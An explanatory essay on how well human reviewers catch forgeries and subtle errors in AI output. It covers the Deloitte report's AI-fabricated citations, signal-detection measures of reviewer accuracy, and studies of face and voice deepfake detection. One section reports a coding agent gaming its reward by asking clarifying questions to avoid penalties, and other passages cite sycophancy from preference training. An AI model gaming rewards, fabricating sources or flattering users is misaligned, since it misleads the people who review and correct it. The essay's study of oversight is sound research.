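# How far familiarity and expertise help people catch forgeries and subtle errors in AI output

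## What a human check must catch and how its reliability is measured

In human review of AI output, a person inspects what an AI system has written, drawn or recommended and decides whether to accept it. Companies and governments rely on such checks because generative AI systems, which produce text, images, sound or code on request, sometimes produce false content that tends to look much like the real thing. It seems obvious that reviewers will do better if they know the person being imitated, the subject, or the system's typical output. Psychologists, forensic scientists and AI researchers have all gathered evidence on how much better they do.

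An Australian case shows the consequences of missing false references. In July 2025 the government published a 237-page report by the consulting firm Deloitte, which it had commissioned to review the IT system behind automated penalties for welfare recipients. According to emails and letters later released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, an official forwarded Deloitte a journalist's enquiry on 22 August. The journalist had heard from a welfare academic that many of the references looked wrong. The report cited two works by the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five separate pages, and Crawford had confirmed that neither existed. Deloitte acknowledged that it had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and that these tools had probably contributed to the errors. The department asked Deloitte to return the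 last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11. Deloitte corrected the references and stood by its findings.

In this case, the report's release depended on approval. Once Deloitte had submitted the report and the department had published it on its website, officials could act on it. Another large consultancy later faced a similar embarrassment. Moon (2026), in *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI*, covered an investigation that found fabrications throughout a KPMG paper on what AI is good for.

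Other approvals become training data for the model. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, shows programmers a suggested edit, which they accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the company trains the model on these choices by reinforcement learning, which scores each output with a numerical reward and makes high-reward outputs more likely. In the paper's simplified example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing. Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward whenever its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The system handles over 400 million requests a day.

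That reward doesn't depend on whether the code is right, so a bug that the programmer accepts earns the same 0.75 as correct code. If programmers accept a certain kind of buggy suggestion six times in ten, it earns 0.35 on average, and training favours showing it over showing nothing. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues apply a similar method to Cursor's coding agent, with a new version as often as every five hours. They caught the model gaming its reward. At one point it put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. They argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark because users need the work done. That argument is fair for a bug that surfaces the same afternoon, but much weaker for one that stays hidden for months.

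### Forged and wrong are different faults

A forgery is an output that passes for the work or likeness of a source it did not come from. The Crawford books are forgeries in this sense. A forgery can be accurate in every word, so a cloned recording of a manager's voice is a forgery even if it gives the correct time of tomorrow's meeting. A chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a drug under its own name has made an error in content, not a forgery.

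The Deloitte report had errors of this kind too. In the enquiry in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations file, the journalist also raised the report's citation of an article by Terry Carney on automation in social security. Carney had written an article for the journal issue cited, though under a different title. The report used it to support a point about modular software architecture, but according to the journalist it argues against "excessive restricted conditionality", a point about welfare policy. Citing a real article for a claim it does not support is a subtle error, meaning a mistake in content that leaves the output plausible on an ordinary reading.

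Reviewers need different checks for the two faults. To expose an invented book, a reviewer has to look beyond the footnote by asking the author or searching a catalogue, or already know what the author has published. A reviewer will catch the misuse of Carney's article only by opening the article and understanding it. One item can have both faults, as when the report attributed an invented quotation to a federal judge and so misstated the law. But skill at one task is poor evidence of skill at the other, so people's success at detecting cloned voices in an experiment is very little evidence of whether they would notice the wrong dose.

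### What a reviewer may know

The academic who raised the alarm, Chris Rudge, researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025), Rudge "instantaneously knew" that something was wrong with one Crawford book because he had never heard of it and its title suggested a subject outside Crawford's field. This is familiarity with the source, meaning prior knowledge of the particular person, voice or author that an output imitates.

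Rudge thought the misquoted court case was more serious than the nonexistent books. Recognising a misstatement of the law takes subject expertise, the trained knowledge of a field that a lawyer or a radiologist has. Rudge immediately guessed that an AI system had hallucinated the book. That guess relies on familiarity with the generator, which is experience of how a kind of AI system typically writes, draws or errs. Anyone who has seen language models invent references will check the footnotes early.

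These kinds of knowledge matter because the evidence of a fault is often not on the page. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates two conditions for detecting a problem: the relevant cues must be available to the reviewer, and the reviewer must be able to notice them. A stranger would see nothing wrong with a well-formatted reference to a book that does not exist, but a colleague of the supposed author could become suspicious from the title alone.

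Still, Rudge's catch is weak evidence about reviewers in general. Rudge had all three kinds of knowledge, so we can't tell which of them made the catch possible. The story also reached the newspapers because the check succeeded. A reader who knew Crawford's work but missed the problem in the footnote would have had no reason to call a journalist. Rudge found up to 20 errors, but to judge how reliable such a check is, we would also need to know how many errors it missed and how many sound references looked suspicious.

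### Counting what gets through

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs and 100 of them are wrong. The base rate, the share of outputs that are wrong before anyone reviews them, is 10%. A reviewer checks them all and flags 80 of the 100 wrong ones, a catch rate of 80%. The reviewer also flags 90 of the 900 correct ones, a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
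| Wrong outputs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good outputs | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Of the 830 items that passed review, 20 are wrong, so the residual error rate (the share of passed items that are wrong) is 2.4%, about a quarter of the rate before review. The reviewer also flagged 170 items, more than half of them good, and someone has to deal with those flags. The residual rate depends on the base rate as well as on the reviewer. If half of the 1,000 outputs had been wrong, the same person working equally well would have passed 550 items, 100 of them wrong, for a residual rate of 18%.

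Percent correct, the usual single measure, can rank a reviewer who catches most errors below one who catches none. The reviewer in this example judged 80 of the 100 wrong items and 810 of the 900 good ones correctly, which gives 89%. Someone who accepted all 1,000 items without reading them would be right about the 900 good ones and score 90%.

Percent correct still ranks reviewers in the wrong order when one of them reads the items but rarely objects. With a catch rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, this reviewer gets 901 items right, or 90.1%, the best score of the three. When most items are good, a reviewer can score well mainly by approving them. But this reviewer lets through 90 of the 100 errors, leaving a residual error rate of 9.2%, compared with 10% with no review.

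Making half the test items bad stops a person who never reads them from scoring above 50%, but people who are equally good at telling the items apart can still get different scores. The entry on signal detection in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example in which people say whether they saw each face earlier. One person recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. Another recognises 98% of the old faces but wrongly claims to recognise half of the new ones. They score 84% and 74% correct, yet on the standard model their memories are equally good and the second person is just readier to say yes. A test with only one kind of item is worse, because a reviewer who flags everything gets full marks when every item contains an error.

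### Separating sensitivity from readiness to flag

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to the perception of faint stimuli, gives each person two scores, one for how well they tell bad items from good ones and one for how readily they flag items. The theory assumes that every item gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Bad items seem more suspicious on average, but impressions vary, so some good items look worse than some bad ones. Plotted separately, the impressions from good and bad items form two overlapping bell curves. The reviewer picks a cut-off and flags whatever lies beyond it. Moving the cut-off to catch more errors also produces more false alarms, so both rates can improve only if the curves overlap less.

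Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the point midway between them, and it measures response bias, the reviewer's general readiness to accept or to flag. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give formulas that need only the catch rate and the false-alarm rate:

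d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The given proportion of the area under the curve lies to the left of that position. For 50%, z is 0, because half the area lies on each side. For 84% it is about 1, and for 16% about −1.

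For the careful reviewer in the example, z(0.80) = 0.84 and z(0.10) = −1.28, so d′ = 2.12 and c = 0.22. A d′ of zero would mean that the reviewer could not tell bad items from good, and the small positive c means a mild leaning towards accepting. For the reviewer who hardly ever objects, d′ is 1.05 and c is 1.8. This reviewer is about half as good at telling bad items from good and leans heavily towards accepting, but neither fact could be seen from a score of 90.1%.

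The remedy depends on which of the two scores is low. Stanislaw and Todorov mention quality-control inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because their cut-off moves. Fixes aimed at the cut-off would fail if the inspectors had instead become worse at seeing the faults. In the 1940s, radiologists were disturbed to find that colleagues classified the same X-ray differently. Different cut-offs turned out to explain part of the disagreement.

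These measures have limits. A reviewer who catches every error in a test, which happens easily when the test is short, has a catch rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. A common fix is to count half an error as missed, so that 25 out of 25 becomes 24.5 out of 25, or 98%. Also, d′ is free of response bias only if both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov point out that researchers can't check this from yes-or-no verdicts alone. They can check it if reviewers also rate their confidence. Researchers use these ratings to plot the catch rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off, and report the area under the resulting receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. An area of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The area is also the share of pairs of one bad and one good item in which the person would pick out the bad one. A d′ of 2.12 corresponds to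 an area of about 0.93, if the assumptions hold.

Researchers have begun to apply the same scheme to the oversight of AI. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs as a signal detection problem. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies of people working with AI usually report only accuracy and agreement with the system. These measures don't show whether the tool's design has changed how much evidence people want before they accept an answer. Such studies could therefore miss automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in language models that audit recommendations. If a long record of working steps changes a model's accuracy as an auditor, the model may have become better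 or worse at detecting flaws, or it may just need less evidence to report one.

### Why alignment researchers study human judges

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want, and much of the training for it relies on human judgments. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, lists "systematic human error" as a research problem. In its *Cognitive Science* agenda, it asks how to train a model well when the judges have limited attention, biases and gaps in their reasoning, and when the model knows more about the task than they do. Systematic errors matter because random mistakes largely cancel out over many ratings, while a weakness that raters share, such as one for confident prose, pushes the model in one direction. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues cite sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear,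 as a sign that training on human preferences can have shallow results.

Checking AI output gets harder as models become more capable. AISI gives the example of code that human judges cannot evaluate just by reading it. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people judge AI work that they could not judge reliably unaided, for instance by giving the rater an AI assistant or having two models argue opposite sides. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists "expertise-limited verification" as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that human judgement of whether a result is correct may be systematically flawed in alignment research itself, and predicts that this research will become harder to supervise.

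In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) foresaw AI answers that "sound plausible but are wrong in nonobvious ways". They proposed testing human judges by experiment without waiting for the AI systems, using people to play the part of the AI. In their main design, two human debaters, one honest and one lying, try to convince a human judge. The experimenters must know the true answer, and the false one must be plausible, or the judge's success would be uninformative. In an informal trial on a question from theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question in a way the honest debater never noticed, and picked the liar.

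Irving and Askell wanted to know whether good judges can be identified in advance, whether training improves them, and whether skill in one field carries over to another. They warned that domain expertise may be quite different from skill at judging a debate, and cited evidence that expert political forecasters can do worse than non-experts.

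## How knowing a face changes people's accuracy in matching real photographs

Psychologists have spent decades measuring how much familiarity with a person's face helps people judge photographs of it. Their standard tool is the matching task, in which a viewer looks at two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. All the photographs are genuine, and both stay in view, so the viewer has nothing to remember. The task is hard only because two photographs of the same person can look very different and photographs of different people can look very similar.

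Interest in matching grew out of a puzzle about witnesses, which Young and Burton (2017) recount in *Recognizing faces*. People remembered faces extremely well in the laboratory, but in several criminal cases of the 1970s witnesses picked out the wrong person, sometimes while feeling certain. The psychologist Vicki Bruce explained the gap in 1982. Laboratories had tested people on the same photographs they had studied, so a high score showed good memory for a picture. People did much worse with a new photograph of the same stranger.

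### Matching strangers

Researchers were slower to notice that people struggle with strangers' faces even when memory plays no part. In *Verification of face identities from images captured on video* (1999), Bruce, Henderson and colleagues showed people a stranger on high-quality video next to an array of ten photographs. The video and photographs were taken in good light and on the same day, so hairstyle and weight had not changed. When the right person was always in the array and held the same pose, viewers still chose wrongly about 25% of the time. With a moving clip, which they could replay as often as they liked, they were wrong about 30% of the time. Viewers did much better than chance, since guessing would have been wrong 90% of the time, but they made these errors under close to ideal conditions.

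In *The Glasgow Face Matching Test*, Burton, White and McNeill (2010) introduced a test of 168 pairs of photographs, with a short form of 40. Both photographs in a pair show the full face but come from different cameras. Young and Burton (2018) note in *Are we face experts?* that scores run from near chance to near perfect, and people who do well once tend to do well again. White, Guilbert and Varela (2022) later made a harder version, *GFMT2*, by varying head angle, expression and distance from the camera.

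A live face doesn't help much either. In 1997 Kemp, Towell and Pike sent shoppers through a supermarket with specially made photo identity cards. The cashiers knew that some cards were fake and that the best performer would earn a bonus. According to Young and Burton, the cashiers challenged about 10% of the people with valid cards and accepted 64% of the fakes whose photograph resembled the shopper. They therefore caught 36% of these fakes with a false-alarm rate of 10%, which gives a d′ of about 0.9 and a criterion of about 0.8. So they were poor at telling the cards apart and strongly inclined to accept them. *Face Recognition in Poor-Quality Video* (Burton, Wilson and colleagues, 1999) adds that the cashiers caught only 66% of fakes even when the photograph bore no particular resemblance to the shopper.

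### Matching people one knows

For their own experiment, Burton and colleagues took clips of 20 lecturers from the security camera at the entrance to the University of Glasgow's psychology department, a cheap VHS system that recorded about four seconds of poor-quality video whenever someone came to the door. They showed the clips to 60 viewers: 20 psychology students whom all of the lecturers had taught, 20 students from other departments, and 20 police officers with an average of 13.5 years' service. Each viewer watched ten of the clips twice, then looked at sharp photographs of all 20 lecturers and rated, from 1 to 7, how sure they were that each person had appeared in the clips.

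The psychology students, who knew the lecturers, were very accurate and mostly used the ends of the rating scale. The other students and the police officers, who didn't know the lecturers, gave only slightly higher ratings to people they had seen than to people they hadn't, and the officers did no better than those students.

Because the picture was so coarse, the researchers suspected that the psychology students were recognising the lecturers by their clothes, build or walk. They tested this on 25 other students who knew the lecturers, by placing a black rectangle over the head or the body in each clip, or by replacing the movement with seven stills. Hiding the body or the walk reduced accuracy slightly, while hiding the head made it fall sharply. The students had been recognising the lecturers' faces, even though strangers could get very little from the footage.

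Because this was a memory task, it may exaggerate the benefit of familiarity. A student who recognises a lecturer in a clip can remember a name, while a stranger has to remember a blurred face. *Matching identities of familiar and unfamiliar faces caught on CCTV images* (Bruce, Henderson and colleagues, 2001) addressed this problem by giving the same matching task to people who did and did not know the targets. Viewers who knew the targets were still highly accurate, and the others were very inaccurate. Familiarity made people better at telling matches from mismatches (a higher d′) but did not change their bias (the criterion). A brief introduction to the faces beforehand helped little unless the researchers encouraged viewers to think about them in a "deep" or "social" way. A reviewer is therefore unlikely to become familiar with someone by glancing through a few reference photographs.

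Familiarity comes in degrees. In *Exploring Levels of Face Familiarity by Using an Indirect Face-Matching Measure*, Clutterbuck and Johnston (2002) asked people to match a picture of a whole face to a picture of only its internal features, such as the eyes, nose and mouth, or only its external ones, such as the hair. With internal features, people were fastest for highly familiar faces, slower for moderately familiar ones and slowest for strangers. Accuracy would be a more useful measure than speed for anyone choosing reviewers, but Burton (2026), in *Representations for face recognition*, points out that people are so accurate with even slightly familiar faces that it is hard to design a task on which they make enough errors to compare. Burton also cites later work by Clutterbuck and Johnston as evidence that a person's ability to match pictures of a face is a good index of how well they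 know it.

### Learning how one face varies

A card-sorting experiment shows most clearly what people learn about a familiar face. In *Variability in photos of the same face*, Jenkins, White and colleagues (2011) shuffled 40 internet photographs of two Dutch celebrities, 20 of each, and asked people to sort them into one pile per person, without saying how many people there were. Twenty British students who had never seen either woman made between 3 and 16 piles, with a median of 7.5, and none sorted the photographs correctly. Almost all of the 20 Dutch volunteers who knew both faces made two perfect piles.

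Nearly all the British students' errors came from splitting each woman into several people. They put the two women in the same pile less than once each on average. As Burton puts it, they could tell people apart but had trouble "telling people together". In a review of photographs for forgeries, this kind of error would produce false alarms, because a genuine picture of a stranger would look like somebody else. The cashiers made the opposite error by accepting lookalikes. The two results are compatible, since the students had only two women to separate and nobody had chosen the women for their resemblance. In *Hits and false positives in face matching*, Megreya and Burton also found no relationship between people's accuracy on matching pairs and their accuracy on mismatched pairs. So a viewer who rarely rejects a genuine photograph of a stranger may be good or bad at catching an impostor.

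Burton's explanation is that people who know a face have learned how that particular face varies with light, age, expression and other conditions. Burton and colleagues collected many photographs of each of several Hollywood actors and analysed each actor separately with principal components analysis, which finds the main dimensions along which a set of images differ. For every actor, the first three dimensions captured the turn of the head, its nod and its distance from the camera. Later dimensions differed between actors. The fourth might capture a smile for Tom Hanks and some other mouth movement for Tom Cruise. The researchers then tried to rebuild a new photograph of Cruise, once from the dimensions of his other photographs and once from Hugh Jackman's. Cruise's own dimensions gave a much better result, while Jackman's kept little beyond the pose and distance, which suggests that knowing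 how one person's face varies is not much help with another's.

On this account, a viewer matching photographs of a stranger can only compare them as images. Most of the difference between any two photographs comes from pose, distance and lighting, which are unrelated to identity. Some evidence comes from upside-down faces, which people find very hard to recognise. In *Unfamiliar faces are not faces* (2006), Megreya and Burton found that people who were good at matching strangers' faces the right way up were also good at matching them upside down. The correlations in three experiments ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, according to *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks*, a later re-examination of this evidence. Skill with upright strangers' faces also predicted skill with familiar faces when those were upside down, but not reliably when they were upright.

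Simulations also show that experience of how a person's face varies between photographs could be enough to improve matching. Burton describes a computer model that was given several thousand photographs, many of some people and only one of others. The more pictures of a person it had processed, the better it matched new ones, and the more it relied on the eyes, nose and mouth instead of the hair and outline. In another simulation, photographs of 1960s pop stars in their twenties were enough for a model to identify them decades later, provided it had learned to group each star's pictures together. These results don't prove that the brain works this way, and Burton doesn't say that it does. Some researchers think that people identify an acquaintance partly through memories and feelings about them.

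Burton cites an experiment in which people judged how hard pairs of photographs would be to match for viewers who had never seen the faces. They rated the pairs as easier when they knew the person themselves. Someone organising a review who knows a politician well will therefore probably overestimate how easily a stranger could check that politician's picture.

### Are people experts on faces in general?

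In *Are we face experts?*, Young and Burton argue that people are experts only on faces they know, whereas many psychologists have held that a lifetime of looking at faces makes nearly everyone an expert on faces in general. They propose that expert performance should rest on long experience, be accurate and be fairly automatic. Recognising a friend meets all three conditions. Identifying a stranger across different photographs meets only the first, and even people who do it for a living, such as passport officers, vary as much as everyone else. Young and Burton accept that people are good at judging a stranger's sex, age or expression, because the cues for these are much the same from one face to the next.

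Sunday and Gauthier (2018) replied in *Face Expertise for Unfamiliar Faces* that familiar faces are the wrong comparison. A violinist plays a new piece at sight less well than one she has practised for years, but sight-reading is still a skill. To see how experience helps with strangers' faces, they would compare them with things people have little practice with, such as upside-down faces. When faces are flashed on a screen, people can match upright strangers above chance at exposures 33 to 70 milliseconds shorter than they need for inverted ones. Sunday and Gauthier also point out that people from small towns, who have presumably seen fewer faces, do worse on a test of learning new ones. They say psychologists first proposed face expertise to explain odd errors, such as those with inverted faces, rather than good performance.

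Young and Burton answered in *The Limits of Expertise in Face Recognition* (2018) that measuring expertise by inversion effects, the extra trouble people have with upside-down faces, risks circular reasoning. Researchers would be calling face recognition expert because it shows these effects, while treating the effects as a sign of expertise because faces show them. Young and Burton also doubt that daily life gives people much practice at identifying strangers. A diner, for example, assumes that whoever comes to the table is the waiter, and may not notice if a different one brings the food. In their simulations, learning a set of familiar faces brought only a small improvement with strangers.

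Much of this disagreement is about the word "expert", since people can be far better with strangers' faces upright than inverted and still be far worse with strangers than with friends. The two sides agree on the point that matters for choosing a reviewer. Sunday and Gauthier write that familiarity "is acquired one face at a time" and that the improvement doesn't transfer to other faces. The small-town studies are the best candidate in the exchange for evidence that general experience with faces makes people markedly better at matching strangers, but they found an effect on learning new faces and none on matching. Having seen many faces is therefore a weak qualification for checking a stranger's picture. A high score on a matching test is a better one, though it may not carry over to people the reviewer knows. White and Burton (2022), in *Individual differences and the multidimensional nature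 of face perception*, note that researchers have seldom studied how people differ in recognising familiar faces.

### Two predictions for forged images

The learned-variation account supports two opposite guesses about what will happen when someone sees a convincing fake photograph of their sibling.

Someone who knows a face might spot a wrong detail in a fake. If a woman's brother smiles in a distinctive way, a fake that gives him a generic smile will look unlike any she has seen him make. A stranger would have to judge the picture without knowing how he smiles. People who know a face also seem to rely more on the eyes, nose and mouth, where they would notice a small mistake more easily.

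But she has also learned to accept a huge range of pictures as her brother, including bad ones, so she may accept the fake too. Jenkins and colleagues found evidence of this tolerance when they asked 20 students to rate how good a likeness each of 480 photographs was, using 12 photographs of each of 40 British celebrities. Celebrities known to more of the students got higher average ratings from the students who knew them, with a correlation of 0.95. This compares celebrities rather than viewers, and very famous people may simply have better photographs in circulation, but it fits the sorting results. British passport rules require someone who has known the applicant for at least two years to certify that the photograph is a true likeness. Jenkins and colleagues argue from their findings that almost any photograph of the applicant will look like a true likeness to such a person.

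Both guesses imply that the sister will rarely reject a genuine photograph, so her false-alarm rate should be low. They differ on how many fakes she catches. With invented figures, the possibilities might look like this:

| Viewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 60% | 30% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Sister who spots wrong details | 85% | 5% | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Sister who tolerates variation | 30% | 5% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

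In the last row, the sister has a higher d′ than the stranger but misses 70% of the fakes, while the stranger misses 40%. A study that reported only d′ would make her look like the better reviewer, and she would be better for someone worried mainly about false alarms.

Matching experiments can't settle which guess is right, because they use only real photographs. When the correct answer is "different", the second picture shows another real person, whose face varies in its own way. Being used to how your brother's appearance varies gives you no reason to accept a photograph of someone else, which may be why familiarity did not shift the criterion for answering "same" in Bruce and colleagues' experiment. A forger, however, tries to make a picture that falls within your brother's range. If the forger succeeds, you can be right that the picture looks like him but wrong about where it came from.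 To find out how often forgeries fool familiar viewers, researchers have to show them forgeries of people they know, such as AI-made images of celebrities, mixed with genuine photographs of the same people.

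## Choosing reviewers who know the source: forged photographs, voices and writing

In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing a celebrity's face helps people spot fake pictures of it. People who know the face might spot fakes more often because they notice wrong details, or less often because they are used to seeing the face vary. The results lean towards them spotting fakes less often. The evidence on voices and writing is more mixed, and some figures quoted in later papers don't measure quite what those papers suggest.

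### Forged photographs of celebrities

The researchers made the fakes with ChatGPT, which passed each request to the image generator DALL·E. For the first of four experiments, they uploaded each of 96 real photographs from an existing collection and asked for a picture of a fictional person of the same gender and ethnicity, in the same light and against the same background. They adjusted the colour, brightness, contrast and blur of each fake by hand to match its photograph, so that viewers couldn't just pick the sharper picture.

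Each of the 110 viewers judged 48 photographs and 48 fakes, and never saw both halves of a matched pair. They were right 43% of the time, worse than guessing, and their average d′ was −0.50. A d′ below zero means they took fakes for real more often than they did photographs. The researchers estimate viewers accepted 62% of the photographs as real and caught only 20% of the fakes.

For the second experiment, the researchers collected photographs of 100 famous people, mostly Hollywood actors, and asked ChatGPT for a new picture of each person in a different pose. ChatGPT would not draw celebrities by name, so the researchers uploaded the photographs without names. It still rejected a few, including Tom Hanks, and the researchers replaced them with other celebrities. The 115 viewers each saw 50 photographs and 50 fakes, with the celebrity's name above every picture. After judging each picture,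 they rated how familiar they had been with that person's appearance, from 1 (extremely unfamiliar) to 7 (extremely familiar).

Overall, viewers were right 52% of the time, no better than guessing. Familiarity mostly changed their answers about the real photographs. From the bottom of the familiarity scale to the top, their acceptance of real photographs rose from 59% to 79%, while their detection of fakes fell from 34% to 29%. The drop in detection is small, but the researchers put the probability that familiarity lowered it at about 96%.

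Kramer and colleagues report d′ and c only for the whole group, but rough values for the two ends of the familiarity scale can be calculated from their four percentages with Stanislaw and Todorov's formulas. As familiarity rises, d′ goes from about −0.2 to 0.25 and c from about 0.3 to 0.7. People who knew a face were slightly better at telling real pictures from fake ones and much more inclined to accept any picture as real. They would be useful for clearing genuine photographs that strangers had doubted, but not for catching forgeries, since they missed about seven in ten.

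The experiment could have hidden a benefit of familiarity if DALL·E made better fakes of the most famous people, because viewers would then have faced the hardest fakes for the faces they knew best. Kramer and colleagues had the impression that those fakes were better, and DALL·E had probably learned from more pictures of those people. The experiment could also have created an apparent benefit, because the real photographs came from an internet search and fans may have recognised some they had already seen.

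Nobody in these experiments judged a fake of someone they had met, and knowing an actor from films is also different from knowing a brother or a colleague. Kramer and colleagues mention that familiarity has helped people detect fake videos, and suggest that sound and its timing with the lips give viewers additional clues.

### Cloned voices of strangers and celebrities

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, provide a baseline for unfamiliar voices. They cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs, a commercial cloning service, and played single clips to 300 people. These people caught 60.8% of the clones and accepted 67.4% of the real voices, which gives a d′ of about 0.7 with almost no bias. Listeners did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech.

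People may also be growing more suspicious of real recordings. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) compares a new listening test with one from 2021. Accuracy on fakes hardly changed (72.9% to 71.2%), but accuracy on genuine speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Measuring only how many fakes people caught would not have shown this decline.

The same problem affects the most encouraging result on familiar voices. In *Hello, It's Me*, Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues (2021) played pairs of clips to 200 Americans and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. Some pairs combined a real clip with a clone of the same speaker. Listeners answered "no" to 50% of these pairs when the speaker was a stranger and to 80% when it was Donald Trump or Michelle Obama. These figures measure only how often listeners caught the clones, though later researchers have cited them as accuracy rates. Listeners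 also doubted genuine pairs more often when the speaker was famous, accepting 76% of them, compared with 91% for strangers.

Listeners could also answer "not sure", which a cautious reviewer might treat as a flag. Counted that way, familiarity raises the catch rate from 83% to 96%, but also the false-alarm rate from 9% to 24%. By a rough calculation, sensitivity (d′) is about 2.3 for strangers and 2.5 for the two famous speakers, while response bias (c) moves from 0.2 to −0.5, so most of the apparent advantage came from listeners being more suspicious. (If only "no" counts as a flag, no listener wrongly rejected a stranger's genuine pair, and d′ for strangers is infinite without a correction.) Perhaps people expect fakes of Donald Trump. When a second version of the survey mentioned fake speech, answers changed significantly for Trump's voice but not for Obama's.

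López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, used a better synthesiser and found that knowing the voice helped much less. They played 28 native Spanish speakers 80 clips, half real and half ElevenLabs clones saying the same words. For the clips of Spanish celebrities in interviews, listeners also said whether they knew the voice. They judged 76.7% of these clips correctly when they knew the voice and 73.9% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be chance.

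That test had only 28 listeners and ten celebrities, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Percent correct could also hide a change in how readily listeners accepted clips as real. Still, knowing the language seems to have mattered more than knowing the speaker. Listeners correctly judged 65.8% of the Spanish clips and 55.2% of the Japanese ones, and 24 of the 28 knew no Japanese. The researchers warn that ElevenLabs may not clone voices equally well in the two languages.

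### The professor's voice

A much more discouraging figure comes from Offenburg University of Applied Sciences in Germany. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviews 12 listening studies, including one in which people recognised a clone of a professor they knew in only 37% of cases. As described there, the result suggests that familiarity makes detection worse, but the original study points to a different conclusion.

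Barnekow, Binder and colleagues (2021), in *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes*, trained a speech synthesiser on about three hours of the professor's lectures and recordings. They then mixed eleven fakes with ten real clips. The fakes included sentences he had never spoken, such as a request to enter an A+ as a grade, and the researchers added noise and echo to the real clips so that studio quality wouldn't give them away. Of the 102 people who took the test, many had never heard him speak. The 37% is an average over four very different groups:

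| Listeners | Number | Fakes detected |
|---|---|---|
| Students who knew him in person | 14 | 63% |
| Students who knew him from online lectures | 19 | 55% |
| Colleagues and other faculty members | 17 | 27% |
| Others, about two-thirds of whom did not know his voice | 52 | 27% |

The students' results suggest that familiarity helps, but the man's colleagues did no better than a group made up largely of strangers. Barnekow et al. offer several explanations for the students' better results. The students were younger and probably had better hearing, they worked with computers, and they may have been more motivated. Some listeners may also have ignored the request to play each clip only once. Any of these could account for the gap, so the study can't show how much of the students' advantage came from knowing the man.

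The percentages are probably also cruder than they look. They match, to within a point, the share of the eleven fakes that a majority of each group judged correctly, which was seven for the students who knew him in person and three for the colleagues. If the researchers calculated them this way, the difference between those two groups comes from four clips, and a fake that 45% of the colleagues spotted would have counted as a miss. The researchers also left out "no idea" answers, which made up 14% of the total.

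### Friends and relatives

The listeners with most to lose from a voice clone are those who know the speaker well, such as a parent who gets a call for help in their child's voice. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, a study of unfamiliar voices, suggests that a clone that fools strangers may be less convincing to partners and friends, because they have robust mental representations of the speaker's voice. But Kanber, Lally and colleagues (2025), in *Representations of personally familiar voices are better resolved in the brain*, report that people recognise familiar voices robustly even as the speaker's delivery changes. A listener who can recognise a voice despite a cold, a bad line or panic may also accept a clone that sounds slightly wrong.

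Friends may hear a difference between a cloned voice and a real one. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, researchers recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other, then asked 47 of them to rate both versions of their own and their friend's voice for qualities such as trustworthiness and competence. They rated the clones the same as the recordings or lower, while strangers tended to rate the clones higher. But someone could find a friend's voice a little less trustworthy than usual without deciding that it's fake, and the ratings don't show how often friends would recognize a clone as fake.

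Having recently learned a voice seems to offer limited protection against deepfakes of it. In the brain-imaging study *Cortical-striatal brain network distinguishes deepfake from real speaker identity*, volunteers learned four voices, reaching 97% accuracy on average, but still accepted some deepfakes of them as the real speaker. The University of York's August 2026 announcement, *Michael Caine lends voice to York deepfake research*, describes a study of a voice people have known for decades. The study compares genuine recordings of the actor with his licensed AI voice, but the announcement gives no results.

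Outside a laboratory, people who hear a cloned voice usually haven't been asked to judge whether it is real. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) studied this situation with seven pairs of relatives or friends. One person in each pair received a staged scam call in the other's cloned voice, from a number they trusted. The calls were highly persuasive. The sample was too small to estimate how often people catch cloned voices, and the reported findings include no genuine calls for comparison, but the study shows that people can accept a clone of a voice they know when they aren't looking for one.

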